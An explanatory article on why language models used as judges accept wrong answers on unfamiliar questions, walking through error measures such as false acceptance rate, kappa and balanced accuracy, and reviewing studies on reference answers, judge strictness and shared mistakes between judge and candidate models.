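# Why language models used as judges accept wrong answers and give unreliable reasons on unfamiliar questions

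## What does an LLM judge do, and how are its mistakes measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another model. Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), to supply the reward signal when they train a new model, and to pick the best of several answers to show a user. A judge is much cheaper than a human grader, but when it has nothing to check an answer against, it often accepts wrong answers. It also writes a confident justification whether or not its verdict is right.

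### The grading set-up

The judge receives a question, a candidate answer to grade and a grading prompt with instructions. It returns a verdict and usually a rationale, which is a written explanation of the verdict. Even when the verdict is correct, the rationale can state something false or leave out what decided the verdict.

Set-ups differ in how many answers the judge sees at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, call grading pointwise when the judge sees one candidate, pairwise when it sees two and listwise when it sees more. The verdict can be a score, a ranking or a selection. The simplest case is a pointwise verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and a short prompt for it might run like this:

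> Decide whether the answer below is correct. Explain any mistakes you find, then finish with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".
>
> Question: Benjamin buys 5 novels at 20 dollars each, 3 history books at 30 dollars each and 2 philosophy books at 45 dollars each. How much does he spend?
>
> Answer: 295 dollars.

The same prompt with a reference answer, meaning an answer that the judge is to treat as the standard of correctness, needs two additions:

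> Decide whether the answer below is correct. Start by comparing it with the reference answer, which is always right. Explain any mistakes you find, then finish with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".
>
> Question: (as before)
>
> Reference answer: 280 dollars.
>
> Answer: 295 dollars.

With the reference, the judge only has to detect that two numbers differ. In reference-free grading, it has to do the sum itself or, for a factual question, rely on what it learned in training. A reference is one kind of external grounding, meaning anything outside the model that it can check an answer against, such as a source text or the result of running a program. Much grading uses no external grounding. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026), judges that supply training signals typically work reference-free, while the automatic verifiers used for mathematics and similar tasks check outputs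 against known solutions.

A pairwise judge, which chooses between two answers instead of grading one, can pick the better answer without deciding whether either is right, and it may pick a winner even when both are wrong. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so researchers commonly run each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on single answers and on pairs, and found that they agreed with human experts more often on pairs. However, every pair in the test had one correct and one incorrect answer, which real use does not guarantee.

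### MT-Bench and the misgraded sums

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) largely made the method popular. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two models had answered better, and asked GPT-4 to vote on the same pairs. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

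The same paper gives early evidence that an LLM judge can accept wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues took ten mathematics questions, had two weak models answer them, and showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 trials. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of the 20. When prompted to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6. When they had it solve the problem in a separate call and added that solution to the grading prompt as a reference, it failed in 3.

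So a judge's inability to solve the problem explains only some of its mistakes. The bookshop question above comes from this paper. Given the question alone, GPT-4 answered 280 dollars. Asked to choose between 115 and 295, both wrong, it wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, gave the total as 295 and declared the second answer correct. Candidate answers could still mislead GPT-4 when the prompt asked it to solve the problem first, because it often repeated a candidate's mistake in its own working.

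These figures come from twenty trials on a 2023 model, so they don't show how often a current judge fails. The remedy has held up better, although the reference answers can themselves be flawed. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as zero when it is 3.

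### Preference and correctness

The 85% figure measures how often GPT-4 preferred the answer that people preferred. Accuracy was one of six qualities the default prompt told it to weigh, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. That is reasonable for a travel blog post. But on a question about lease accounting, both the human voter and the judge can prefer a fluent wrong answer, and the case still counts as agreement. The 85% is also an average. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, where almost any sensible grader would pick the same side.

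*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference. The researchers sampled GPT-4o's answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and assembled 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A GPT-4o judge with a fixed prompt scored 79.5% on MT-Bench's human preferences but 56.6% on these pairs, where tossing one coin per pair would score 50%. The score fell partly because every pair concerns a question that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. But the same judge did no better, at 53.9%, on pairs that the researchers built from another model's answers. A stronger reasoning model, o3-mini at its high setting, reached 80.9%, so the gap depends heavily on the judge's ability.

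In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that judges are usually validated by their correlation with human scores, which assumes that the human scores measure the right thing. They examined three papers that used the same well-known set of human ratings of summaries. For fluency, the three papers gave their judges different instructions, and none followed the human raters' original procedure of comparing several summaries on a five-point scale.

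Some developers now check a judge against a second judge. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade its judge-scored answers and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of grades, with no change in the ranking of models. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, but weaker evidence that the grades are right, because two models that make the same mistake will also agree.

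Measuring correctness requires labels from someone who has the answer. For *No Free Labels*, finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, then graded models' responses using those solutions. Three annotators labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear consensus. Such labels still depend on the grading rule. The annotators were told to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a judge that accepted a response with a small error in its working would be measured as too lenient.

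### Counting the mistakes

In a made-up example, 100 answers have such labels, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a judge has graded them all without a reference.

| | Judge marks it correct | Judge marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of answers that are in fact correct, is 80%. The usual measures follow from the four inner cells:

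- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct: 12/20 = 60%. Many papers call it the false positive rate.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge marks wrong: 4/80 = 5%. Many papers call it the false negative rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 76/88 = 86%.
- Raw agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (76 + 8)/100 = 84%.
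- Cohen's kappa (κ) is agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. If the judge handed out its 88 acceptances at random, it would match the labels on 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 72.8% of answers. κ is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers: (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) = 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

A judge can accept most of the wrong answers it sees and still have a respectable agreement of 84% and precision of 86%. A program that marks every answer correct would have an agreement and a precision of 80%, and a false rejection rate of zero. F1, a popular score that averages precision with the share of correct answers accepted, would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, because its formula leaves out the wrong answers that the judge correctly rejects. Only the false acceptance rate, now 100%, and κ, now 0, would show that the program cannot tell right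 answers from wrong ones. If 95 of the hundred answers were correct, the program's agreement would be 95%.

In real validations, raw agreement can make a judge look accurate simply because most answers have the same label. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, checked on 105 responses whether its judge could tell faithful descriptions from inaccurate ones. The judge matched the authors' labels on 102 of them but had a κ of 0, because it called every response faithful and missed all three inaccuracies. The same problem occurs when most answers are wrong. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a dummy judge that failed every proof agreed with the human pass-or-fail labels on 71.5% of 200 items. Raw agreement also overstates the performance of judges that clearly can tell good answers from bad ones. The best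 configuration in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, matched human raters 91.1% of the time, with a κ of 0.746. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 65%.

κ has its own problem, which is that it moves with the base rate. Give the invented judge a harder set, with 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and let it err at exactly the same rates. It now accepts 19 of the correct answers and 48 of the wrong ones. Agreement drops from 84% to 51%, precision from 86% to 28% and κ from 0.41 to 0.19, though nothing about the judge has changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this reason that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For the invented judge it is (95% + 40%)/2 = 67.5% on both sets.

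The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. In one of their cases, about 8% of 1,000 model responses broke a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but someone who publishes whatever the judge accepts will care far more about false acceptances, and is better served by seeing the two error rates separately.

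A judge's error rates depend on the kinds of wrong answers it is given, though not on how many there are. A judge that catches crude errors may accept subtle ones, or errors on out-of-distribution questions, which are unlike the material it was trained on. The rates are also easy to estimate badly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which is to run the judge on a small set of answers with known labels and count its mistakes. But the false acceptance rate uses only the wrong answers in that set, and the risk-prediction study had just three. Even with 20 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts 12, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%.

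### From error rates to reported accuracy

Most readers of a benchmark see only the share of a model's answers that the judge marked correct, not a table like the one above. A short derivation shows how that share relates to the share that is actually correct.

Every answer that the judge accepts is either correct or wrong. Correct answers make up a share of the total equal to the base rate, and the judge accepts all of them except those it falsely rejects, which contributes base rate × (1 − false rejection rate). Wrong answers make up the remaining share, 1 − base rate, and the judge accepts a fraction of them equal to the false acceptance rate. Adding the two parts gives

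reported accuracy = base rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false acceptance rate

The invented judge's acceptance rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88, which matches the 88 acceptances in the table. A model that is right 80% of the time therefore scores 88%, and a model that is right 20% of the time on the harder set scores 67%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same identity in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to work out when scores are too high and when they are too low. The two errors cancel when the base rate equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates. The score is too high below that point and too low above it. For a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the errors cancel at a base rate of 75%. For the invented judge they cancel at 92%, so it overrates any model that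 answers fewer than 92% of questions correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) extends the result to pairwise judging, where the reported win rate differs from the true human preference rate in the same way.

Rearranging the identity shows what happens to comparisons between models:

reported accuracy = false acceptance rate + base rate × (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

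For the invented judge, this is 0.60 + 0.35 × base rate. A model that gets everything wrong scores 60%, a perfect one scores 95%, and a real improvement of ten points raises the score by 3.5 points. Collot and colleagues note that the multiplier, 0.35 here, is Youden's J, which medical statisticians have long used to rate diagnostic tests.

All of this assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models' answers. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, but the second writes more plausible wrong answers, so the judge accepts 80% of them instead of 60%. The first model then scores 77.5% and the second 87.5%.

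## How often do judges accept wrong answers, and on which questions?

How often an LLM judge accepts wrong answers depends on the judge, the questions and what the prompt contains. In most tests without a reference answer, judges lean towards accepting answers, while some judges given one are too strict. Judges agree with experts much less often on questions the judges could not answer themselves, although part of that drop comes from how researchers measure it.

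### How common over-acceptance is

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Without one, the judges tended to mark wrong answers correct. Adding one reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. On a subset of answers that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

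Judges also tend to give high scores when they rate responses on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models, three of them trained for judging, rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and they changed when the same judge was run again. A judge that rates nearly everything highly will not filter out much, but the study can't give a false acceptance rate because its dataset records which of two responses is preferred, not which is correct.

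Judges accept fewer wrong answers when they are given the correct answer, but this doesn't always eliminate the problem. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and another model's solution. A program labeled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) matched the labels about 89% of the time when they gave one-word verdicts. In roughly 60–65% of their errors, they accepted a solution labeled wrong.

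The split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections understates the judges' tendency to accept, because they were given about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. An estimated 68% of the answers were correct, based on the published accuracy of the two models that wrote the solutions, weighted by the size of each benchmark. Phi-4 misjudged 10.45% of answers. If 60–65% of those errors were acceptances, it accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers and rejected only 5–6% of the correct ones.

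Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The three judges all scored about 88% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and between 79% and 80% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Laddha and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to the common sense that the questions demand. However, the judges only had to compare the student's choice with the correct letter. Since three different models scored within 0.2 points of each other on such an easy comparison, another possible explanation is that the labelling program sometimes misread the student's choice.

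A judge can also pass nearly everything because it was prompted to check the wrong property. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies the explanations that language models write when a rule system denies a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The model's explanation correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home. The study counts an explanation as valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, which a program can determine exactly from the rules.

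Three judges each rated 2,800 such explanations, written by 20 models. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a random valid explanation gets a higher rating than a random invalid one, was 0.56–0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

An explanation that gives a true reason deserves a high rating for correctness even if it is useless as advice, so the 84–89% is not a false acceptance rate. A better sign of leniency is that the ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a rule behind the denial from those that did not (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), although the judges were asked nearly that question. They did better when asked more specifically whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97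 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

Majority voting helps little if the judges make the same mistakes. The best panel of three in Laddha and colleagues' tests scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by the AICET project at the National University of Singapore, found that even its best 14-model ensemble had twice the maximum error of a method that uses human labels to correct for each judge's bias.

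### Judges that are too strict

Judges can also reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers against the official answers and compared their grades with an LLM judge's. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Since 28% of the answers were wrong, it accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail, while the human graders accepted them.

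References can cause this kind of strictness. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges given only a reference assign low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging scores from several judges does not help, because they share the error. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a judge with reference answers gave too little credit to free-text answers. It underrated answers from Qwen2.5-14B the most, even though the judge was a fine-tuned version of that model.

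The same judge can accept wrong answers and mark down correct ones. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well an assistant remembers its user, researchers manually reviewed two judges' mistakes. POLLUX made 77, most commonly calling a correct answer incomplete (19 cases) and treating a wrong answer as merely over-informative (also 19). DeepSeek-R1 made 96, which included passing 21 wrong answers as correct and another 11 as over-informative.

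A reference is most likely to mislead when many different answers would be acceptable. In one test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking 310 summaries for errors marked more correct sentences as wrong when it had a model summary as a reference. The effect is uncertain, since it was statistically significant under the study's strict scoring method (p = 0.047) but not under its generous one (p = 0.133). It is plausible, though, because a good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out.

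The wording of the prompt can also make a judge too lenient or too strict. Laddha and colleagues told their judges to act as various characters. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it played a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible working. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it played a highly critical academic reviewer and reasoned at length, because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. The strongest judges' accuracy barely changed when they gave one-word verdicts, and Qwen3-14B's varied by only 0.08 points across all six characters.

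### An experiment with and without references

Krumdick and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which questions judges grade wrongly. They had six models answer their 160 finance questions and the 40 MT-Bench questions whose references they had corrected, and experts labelled the resulting 1,200 responses. Five of the models then served as judges, while Gemma 2 2B was excluded because it could not keep to the required format. Every judge had also answered every question, so the researchers could compare how well it graded responses to questions it had answered correctly and to questions it had missed.

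The finance questions are hard but have definite answers. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and the model must work out how the lease affects the accounts for calendar year 2023. The reference answer is a charge of $7,875, which is nine months' share of the total spread evenly over the two years. GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models, answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 46%.

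The judges graded 1,036 single responses as correct or incorrect and chose the better answer in 604 pairs. They did both tasks with no reference answer, with their own earlier answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The researchers took the majority of five verdicts each time to reduce noise. The table shows the judges' agreement (κ) with the expert labels.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, own reference | Pairs, human reference | Single, no reference | Single, own reference | Single, human reference |
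|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
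| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o chose between two answers without a reference, its κ was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had missed. If guessing is right half the time, it chose the correct answer in roughly 89% and 65% of pairs, respectively. The human reference raised κ on the missed questions to 0.83. When GPT-4o graded single answers to the questions it had missed, its κ without a reference was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The reference raised it to 0.81.

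The human reference gave the highest κ in every row, for pairs and for single answers. It also mattered more than the judge's size. Over all single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a κ of 0.63 with a human reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without one. A second prompt, which the researchers wrote from scratch, gave similar results. With that prompt, the human reference raised GPT-4o's κ for single answers to missed questions from 0.10 to 0.67.

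### Self-written, wrong and random references

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helps mainly on questions it answered correctly, where it needs the least help. Using its own answers raised GPT-4o's κ on pairs from 0.78 to 0.86 where those answers were correct, and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 where they were wrong. The pattern is less clear for single answers. On questions they had missed, Llama and Qwen did slightly better with their own wrong answers as references than with no reference, though the margins of error overlap. In ordinary use, a developer doesn't know which of the judge's answers are wrong, so they can't tell which references to leave out.

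Krumdick and colleagues then asked whether human references help because people wrote them or because they are correct. They compared five conditions across all the judges, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. With no reference, κ was 0.46, and a random reference from a different question didn't clearly change it (0.50). Human references raised κ to 0.69, and GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked, raised it to 0.61. When people edited an error into a correct reference, κ fell to 0.21. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the reference being correct, and a subtly wrong reference is worse than none.

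Wrong references lowered the false acceptance rate but raised the false rejection rate. Judges marked correct answers wrong for contradicting the reference, which the prompt had told them was always correct. They still accepted some answers that contradicted the reference, mostly through errors such as stating that the answer and the reference agreed when they did not. GPT-4o occasionally overruled the reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, an American savings scheme. GPT-4o pointed out the inaccuracies and correctly accepted the answer. None of the other judges did this.

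### Does the judge's own ability explain the gap?

Not knowing the answer may not fully explain why a judge grades worse on the questions it misses. Those questions are also harder, so most of the other models' answers to them are wrong, which by itself changes κ. One sign of this is that Yi's κ for all single answers without a reference was 0.38, higher than on the questions it had answered correctly (0.23) or those it had missed (0.18).

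The published scores are enough to estimate how much the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, differed between the two groups of questions. For any judge, (F1 − κ)/(1 − κ) equals the harmonic mean of the base rate and the share of answers the judge accepts. For GPT-4o with a human reference, F1 was 0.86 and κ was 0.59 on the questions it had answered correctly, which gives 0.66. On the questions it had missed, F1 was 0.84 and κ was 0.81, which gives 0.16. If GPT-4o with a reference accepted about as many answers as were correct, then roughly two-thirds of the answers were correct in the first group and about one in six in the second.

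That difference alone could explain the gap for single answers. The invented judge from the earlier worked example accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, whatever the question.

| | κ, invented judge | κ, GPT-4o without a reference | F1, invented judge | F1, GPT-4o without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (base rate about 66%) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
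| Questions missed (base rate about 16%) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

A judge whose mistakes were unrelated to what it knew could have produced almost the same figures. Other combinations of error rates would fit as well, so the match does not mean that GPT-4o had these ones.

The pairs are better evidence because each has one correct and one wrong answer. This makes the base rate the same for both groups of questions, yet GPT-4o's κ still fell from 0.78 to 0.30. The recovery with a human reference is stronger evidence still. The reference changed neither the questions nor the responses, so neither difficulty nor the base rate can explain the rise in κ from 0.30 to 0.83. The responses to hard questions also can't have been too long or muddled for GPT-4o to follow, since it could judge them once the reference supplied the missing information.

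The recovery could reflect the general difficulty of the questions rather than the judge's own ability to answer them. Wrong answers to hard questions may be more plausible and could fool even a judge that had solved the problem, and a reference would help with those too. A cleaner test would compare verdicts on the same response from a judge that had answered the question correctly and one that had not. The data would allow this comparison, but Krumdick and colleagues report each judge separately.

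Part of the recovery may come from the experiment's design, because the annotators graded from the same references as the judge. They were told to treat each reference as correct even if they noticed an error in it, so a judge given a wrong reference could agree with them on a wrong grade. The references do contain slips. One uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000, although the final percentage is the same. The checked GPT-4o answers suggest that this effect is limited, because they raised κ from 0.46 to 0.61 even though the annotators did not grade from them.

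A judge that relies on its own mistaken answer will accept responses that repeat the mistake and reject correct responses that contradict it. κ counts both as disagreement, so even a real drop in κ does not mean that the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers. The paper plots the two error rates for all questions together and does not separate out those the judge had answered incorrectly. Precision, however, does fall with the base rate. At the invented judge's error rates, it would be 75% on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and 23% on those it had answered incorrectly.

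The results on self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, have a similar weakness. With every type of reference, the judges on average had a higher false acceptance rate for their own answers than for other models' answers. The gap was largest with no reference or a self-written one, and a human reference narrowed it. Krumdick and colleagues treat this as self-preference, but a judge without self-preference could show the same gap by repeating its own mistakes. Its own wrong answers all come from questions it missed, while the other models' wrong answers include many to questions it had answered correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare a judge's verdicts on its own and others' wrong answers to the same missed questions.

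### Newer judges

All five judges date from 2024. Krumdick and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026 but kept the same models, partly because experts would have had to grade each new model's answers. A leading model from late 2026 would probably answer most of these questions correctly, which would raise its overall agreement with the experts, but it might still be no better at grading the questions it missed.

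Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's July 2026 study comes closest to a replication, because it tests what each judge knows about the task before measuring what a reference changes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, from October 2026, also found a large effect. On 500 test pairs, a judge with neither a reference nor the relevant source knowledge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. Giving it the source knowledge raised this to 0.852, and giving it a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage was mechanical, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference and the judge could recognise them by matching the text. With the reference, it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. The gain could be smaller with free-text answers, where a correct response can use different words.

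## Why do a judge's mistakes lean towards acceptance?

Lack of knowledge explains why a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but not why it accepts so many of both. A judge that guessed by tossing a coin would accept only half of each. The lean towards acceptance has at least five possible causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two faults. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer is, and says "correct" whenever that impression clears a threshold. Right answers seem more correct on average, but the impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the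 position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. When c is negative, the threshold is low and the judge leans towards accepting answers, while a positive c means it leans towards rejecting them.

Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

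Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The rates for judges A and B below come from a study on perovskites, a class of crystalline materials. For judge A, the two z values are 0.759 and 0.202. d′ is their difference, 0.56, and c is minus half their sum, −0.48.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
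|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.56 | −0.48 |
| Judge B | 69.3% | 11.1% | 1.73 | +0.36 |
| Judge A with its lean removed | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Judge A with judge B's sensitivity | 91% | 35% | 1.73 | −0.48 |

Judge A is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and leans towards accepting, while judge B is much better at it and leans towards rejecting. The last two rows each show judge A with one of its two faults corrected. Either correction would cut its false acceptance rate from 58% to less than 40%, but removing the lean would also make it reject more right answers.

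A simpler model in *Judging the Judges* (2024) leads to the same conclusion. In this model, a judge knows the right verdict on some share of answers and guesses on the rest, saying "correct" with a fixed probability. The share it knows equals its acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Judge A would know the verdict on 20% of answers and guess "correct" on 72% of the rest, while judge B would know 58% and guess "correct" on 27% of the rest.

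A judge can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still lean towards accepting or rejecting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, reports that language models in that role tend to accept too many answers, but that AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.33 and a criterion (c) of +0.89, which indicates a lean towards rejection. Any explanation of why judges lean towards acceptance has to allow for such exceptions.

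### The judge and the candidate share a mistake

If a judge shares the error that led a model to a wrong answer, it will tend to accept that answer. Judges should therefore accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, and those of similar models more readily than those of dissimilar ones.

Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them.

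In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects verdicts. Six models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjusting for how readily each judge accepts answers and how easily each model's mistakes are accepted. When models answered again without seeing the wrong answer, 79% of the new answers matched the original mistake or were compatible with it. This suggests that judges accept their own mistakes because they still hold the same belief, rather than simply because they like their own phrasing.

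The same pattern appears in text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more accurate a model's answers become if it keeps only those a judge accepts. The improvement was smallest when a model judged itself, larger when the judge came from the same model family and largest when it came from a different one. More accurate models also accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers. This may be partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they answer, so the mistakes that remain are the ones their checking missed.

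Two judges can also make the same mistake about an answer that neither of them wrote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. One test used HealthBench, in which physicians have marked whether a chatbot's replies to health questions meet specific criteria. Jev disagreed with the physicians on 92 verdicts, and the LLM judges made the same mistake 55.8% of the time. The paper estimated that this figure would have been 27.5% if their errors had been independent of Jev's, based on how often each LLM judge made the same mistake on other replies with the same criterion and the same physician verdict.

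However, these shared mistakes included wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. The researchers also examined 12 of Jev's most confident HealthBench errors, six of them wrong acceptances and six wrong rejections. The LLM judges repeated Jev's verdict in 32 of 36 cases, so they must have repeated at least 14 of the 18 wrong rejections. With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, they repeated 13 of 18 wrong acceptances but only 3 of 18 wrong rejections. This suggests a lean towards acceptance, but this sample also contains only 12 errors. On six of the study's seven sets of ratings on a scale, the LLM judges were stricter on average than the human raters.

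The main objection to shared mistakes as the cause of the lean is that a judge with a mistaken belief also rejects right answers that contradict it. Suppose a judge gets 100 questions wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. A weak model gets 80 of the same questions wrong and, at the 60% rate above, gives the judge's wrong answer to 48 of them. The judge accepts those 48 and rejects the weak model's 20 right answers. A stronger model gets only 50 of the 100 wrong, so the judge accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones. The two kinds of error balance when the model being graded gets 62.5 of the 100 wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Scores based on that key were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied it and too low for more accurate ones. Shared mistakes can therefore explain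 a net lean towards acceptance only when the model being graded fails on a large enough share of the questions that the judge fails on.

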